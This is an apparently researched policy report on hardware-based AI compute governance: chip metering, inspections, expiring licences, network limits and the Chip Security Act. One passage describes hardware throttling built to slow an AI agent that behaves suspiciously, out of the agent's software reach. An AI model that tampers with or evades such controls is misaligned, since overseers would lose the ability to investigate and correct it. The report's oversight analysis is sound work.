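Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that sufficiently wide use would take another four years. Fast growth in computing capacity makes the second delay less serious. If the world's capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips that exist when the new ones go on sale will provide less than 3% of it four years later. But those older chips could still train a capable model, and anyone who wanted to avoid the rules would look for them.

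Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose, then asked whether the policies would still work if a forbidden training run needed fewer chips. Seven proposals include a register of chip locations, five restrict the links between chips, four include kill switches and three include renewable licences. These counts show which policies are popular with the proposals' writers, but give little evidence of what engineers can build.

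Monitoring chips at known sites should still work as the number of chips needed falls, because inspectors check each chip individually. If that fails, inspectors can cut the power, which requires no special hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten see on-chip mechanisms mainly as a way to let permitted work continue at a lower monitoring cost. These mechanisms can help find a hidden cluster only if its chips already contain them.

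### Signed records of use

Signed usage records would let a developer prove that it had stayed below a legal limit without showing anyone its model. The cheapest design uses the H100's existing counters, which track its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia made the counters for finding faults and firmware can access them.

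A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would check everything that went in or out, and erase its keys if someone opened the enclosure. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third design scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari suspects that such small circuits would leave too little room for protection against tampering.

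A count of operations also doesn't show what the operations were for. If the records of 10,000 chips add up to 10^26 operations, the chips may have trained one large model or run thousands of small jobs. Under one proposal, firmware would regularly save a fingerprint of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the weights do). Inspectors could later pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the declared training run to see whether the fingerprints match.

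Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by checking a small random sample of chips. If a developer secretly uses 10% of its chips for the run, an inspector who examines 44 chips has a 99% chance of picking at least one of those chips, because 1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99. If the developer uses only 1%, the inspector needs to examine about 460 for the same chance. The size of the cluster hardly affects these numbers. The calculation assumes that the chips keep accurate records and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden run, and researchers are still working on both.

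### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would let a chip work only for a set time or number of operations. The owner would then need a new licence from the chip's maker or a regulator, who could refuse if the chip had failed a location check. A smuggler can keep a chip from contacting a landmark server, but could not run it for long without renewing its licence.

Shorter licences limit how much computing smuggled chips can do. Suppose that smugglers obtain 10,000 H100s, each with a new 90-day licence, and run them at 30% of their top speed. The chips would complete about 2.3×10^25 operations before they stopped, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With one-week licences, they would complete only 1.8×10^24. But if the licensing system broke down for more than a week, one-week licences would also cause every legitimate data centre to stop.

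Parts of the idea already exist. Intel has sold processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock, and Ansari describes a similar RAND design that would slow an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its speed. Other researchers have published detailed circuit designs. But no chip can yet enforce its licence against an owner with the time and equipment to attack it.

The political obstacle may be larger, because few governments would want their banks and hospitals to depend on chips that Washington could refuse to relicense. Some researchers suggest requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

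### Slowing a chip down

A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) considers an AI agent that starts to behave suspiciously. Shutting down its chips would stop everyone else's work on them, while a slowdown would give people time to investigate. The controls would be in the hardware, where the agent could not change them through software.

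The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older GPU, and reduced parts of its memory system to as little as one eighth of normal. They measured the effect on prefill and decode, the two stages of answering a request:

| Change to the simulated GPU | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Eight times the delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% |
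| One eighth of the cache's reply rate | 66% | 19% |
| One eighth of the access to each core's local memory | 63% | 17% |

Prefill reuses a lot of data from the *cache*, a small, fast store on the chip, so it suffers when the cache shrinks. Decode spends much of its time waiting for data, so longer delays hurt it more. Each control would add at most about 10,700 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number for a GPU. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, which is about 57 microseconds on an A100. (The paper's figure of roughly 50 milliseconds appears to be a slip.)

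These results are promising, but nobody has built such a chip, and the tests covered inference rather than training. The study also does not establish how to detect a dangerous job or who may trigger the slowdown. A job on a chip slowed by 80% takes five times as long, so someone with five times as many chips could still serve the same number of users.

### Limits on the network between chips

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so a regulator could try to limit those links. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would let chips exchange data freely within an approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. Sending a 1-terabyte model over such a link would take about 17 minutes, so ordinary training, in which chips exchange results about once a second, would be impossible between groups.

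Newer training methods need far less communication between machines. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a model built by a decentralised network, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. By 2025, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, though it was unclear whether models trained this way could keep up with the best ones. Ansari also found no published analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

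Monitoring the network is easier than restricting it, because switches can record traffic without any change to the chips. Encrypting the data doesn't hide the traffic patterns that reveal a training run. Inspectors who don't trust the company running the switches would need their own sensors.

### How secure would the mechanisms have to be?

A chip's owner can keep it in a laboratory for months, so no mechanism is likely to be completely tamper-proof. Ansari suggests judging mechanisms by who might attack them. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws to exploit, and signed firmware and existing security features can largely prevent such attacks. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack some chips physically. A state could take individual chips apart, but doing that to thousands would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger from states is tampering during design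 or manufacture, which could affect every chip of a given type.

High attack costs protect a mechanism only if each chip has to be attacked separately. One software flaw, or a secret that all chips share, could defeat the protection on every chip at once. Ansari therefore recommends a standard like that of nuclear inspections, under which cheating should be expensive and leave evidence that inspectors can find later. That would suit a treaty whose members accept inspections, but it would do little about smuggled chips in a country that keeps inspectors out.

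### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

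Supporters of the Chip Security Act then sought to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the bill includes the Act. The House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

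The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June would not make location checks compulsory. The Commerce Department could instead accept regular audits at the customer's site, or regular statements from a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips. It could also choose another method, and set different requirements for different countries and companies. The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law:

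| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to use |
| 270 days | Propose rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | Report on stronger mechanisms |
| About 4 years | Last date to require the stronger mechanisms from that first report |

The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. But the main requirement is to detect chips smuggled into countries such as China, so it would not stop a remote customer from renting chips.

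In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that these deadlines are too long and that the March version called for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the second objection is persuasive because a company with advance notice could borrow chips to replace missing ones. The department could fix this by requiring surprise audits in its rules.

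BIS would have few officials to carry out audits, so it would have to rely mostly on automated checks and companies' own statements. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would create work for ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. The estimate leaves out much of what chipmakers might spend, because the office does not count export licence conditions as a new burden on companies.

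In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

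Other evidence supports Foster's account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The basic technology therefore exists, but it has not been tested on millions of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

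### Would a location check be a backdoor?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had a *backdoor*, a hidden way for an outsider to get in or take control. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips did not have backdoors or kill switches and never should. He argued that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit any built-in kill switch, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software under the customer's control.

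Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires only evidence of a chip's location. The June version states that it does not direct officials to require kill switches, hardware changes for location checks, *geofencing* (disabling a chip outside a permitted area), or any mechanism that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast says the US needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

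Supporters also argue that checks could help sales. The original bill, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. Three companies that develop location technology made a similar argument to congressional leaders in June 2026, according to an NBC report relayed by 杨. The companies acknowledged they would profit from the bill.

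Nvidia's objection is strong against renewable licences, which are a form of kill switch, but weak against a location check. A chip that signs a random number reveals roughly where it is and gives the server no control over the chip. Any service that contacts millions of chips could still have security flaws, so its design matters. The June wording does not clearly forbid officials from requiring a kill switch, though it does not order them to require one.

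Buyers may distrust the chips even if the law is narrow. China's questioning of Nvidia shows that a proposal alone can create a commercial problem, although Beijing also had its own reasons to favour Huawei. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China attacked the plan to add three chip bills to the defence bill. Publishing the design of the security circuits would let outside experts look for backdoors, though buyers would still have to trust that the factory had followed the design.

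### Chips whose designer also runs the data centre

Most research on these mechanisms concerns Nvidia GPUs, but the June version of the Chip Security Act would also apply to custom chips. It covers chips according to their export classification, so it would apply to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips when the companies sent them abroad. Chips in the United States would be exempt. Google could probably meet the requirement for its own data centre in Singapore by regularly certifying that it still controlled every chip. If it sold TPUs to a Malaysian cloud company, it would probably need audits or location checks.

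The technology should be adaptable to TPUs. Any chip with a secret key and secure firmware can reply to a landmark server, and Google helped to start two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, that design circuits for this purpose. Throttling would need more work because TPUs lack the kind of cache in the simulated GPU, but engineers could slow the TPUs' main memory instead. On Google's Ironwood TPU, halving the memory's speed would cut the maximum output from 38 tokens a second to 19 for a model that filled the memory and used every weight for each token.

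Signed records are harder to trust when the company that designs a chip also runs the data centre. When a cloud company uses Nvidia's chips, Nvidia issues the keys and another company operates the building, so the two would have to cooperate to falsify a record. Google designs the TPU, controls its firmware and often runs the data centre too. In that case, even a correct signature would prove little to someone who did not already trust Google, because Google could issue a valid key to a different device.

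This weakness hardly matters for smuggling, because Google has little reason to send its own chips secretly to China and a great deal to lose if it did. It matters much more for limits on training, because a developer that designs its own chips might gain a lead over its rivals by under-reporting its training. An independent body could issue the keys and test a random sample of chips, but it would also need to know that the company was not using chips the body did not know about.

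Inspectors could also use equipment that does not depend on the chip's designer, such as their own meters for power and network traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten think this might work for chips with no built-in security, but leave open whether it could cover every case. Power meters have detected most training runs in small tests and simulations, and the same physics should apply to a TPU. Researchers would need to test the meters on a large cluster of custom chips, with the company's permission, before a regulator could rely on them.
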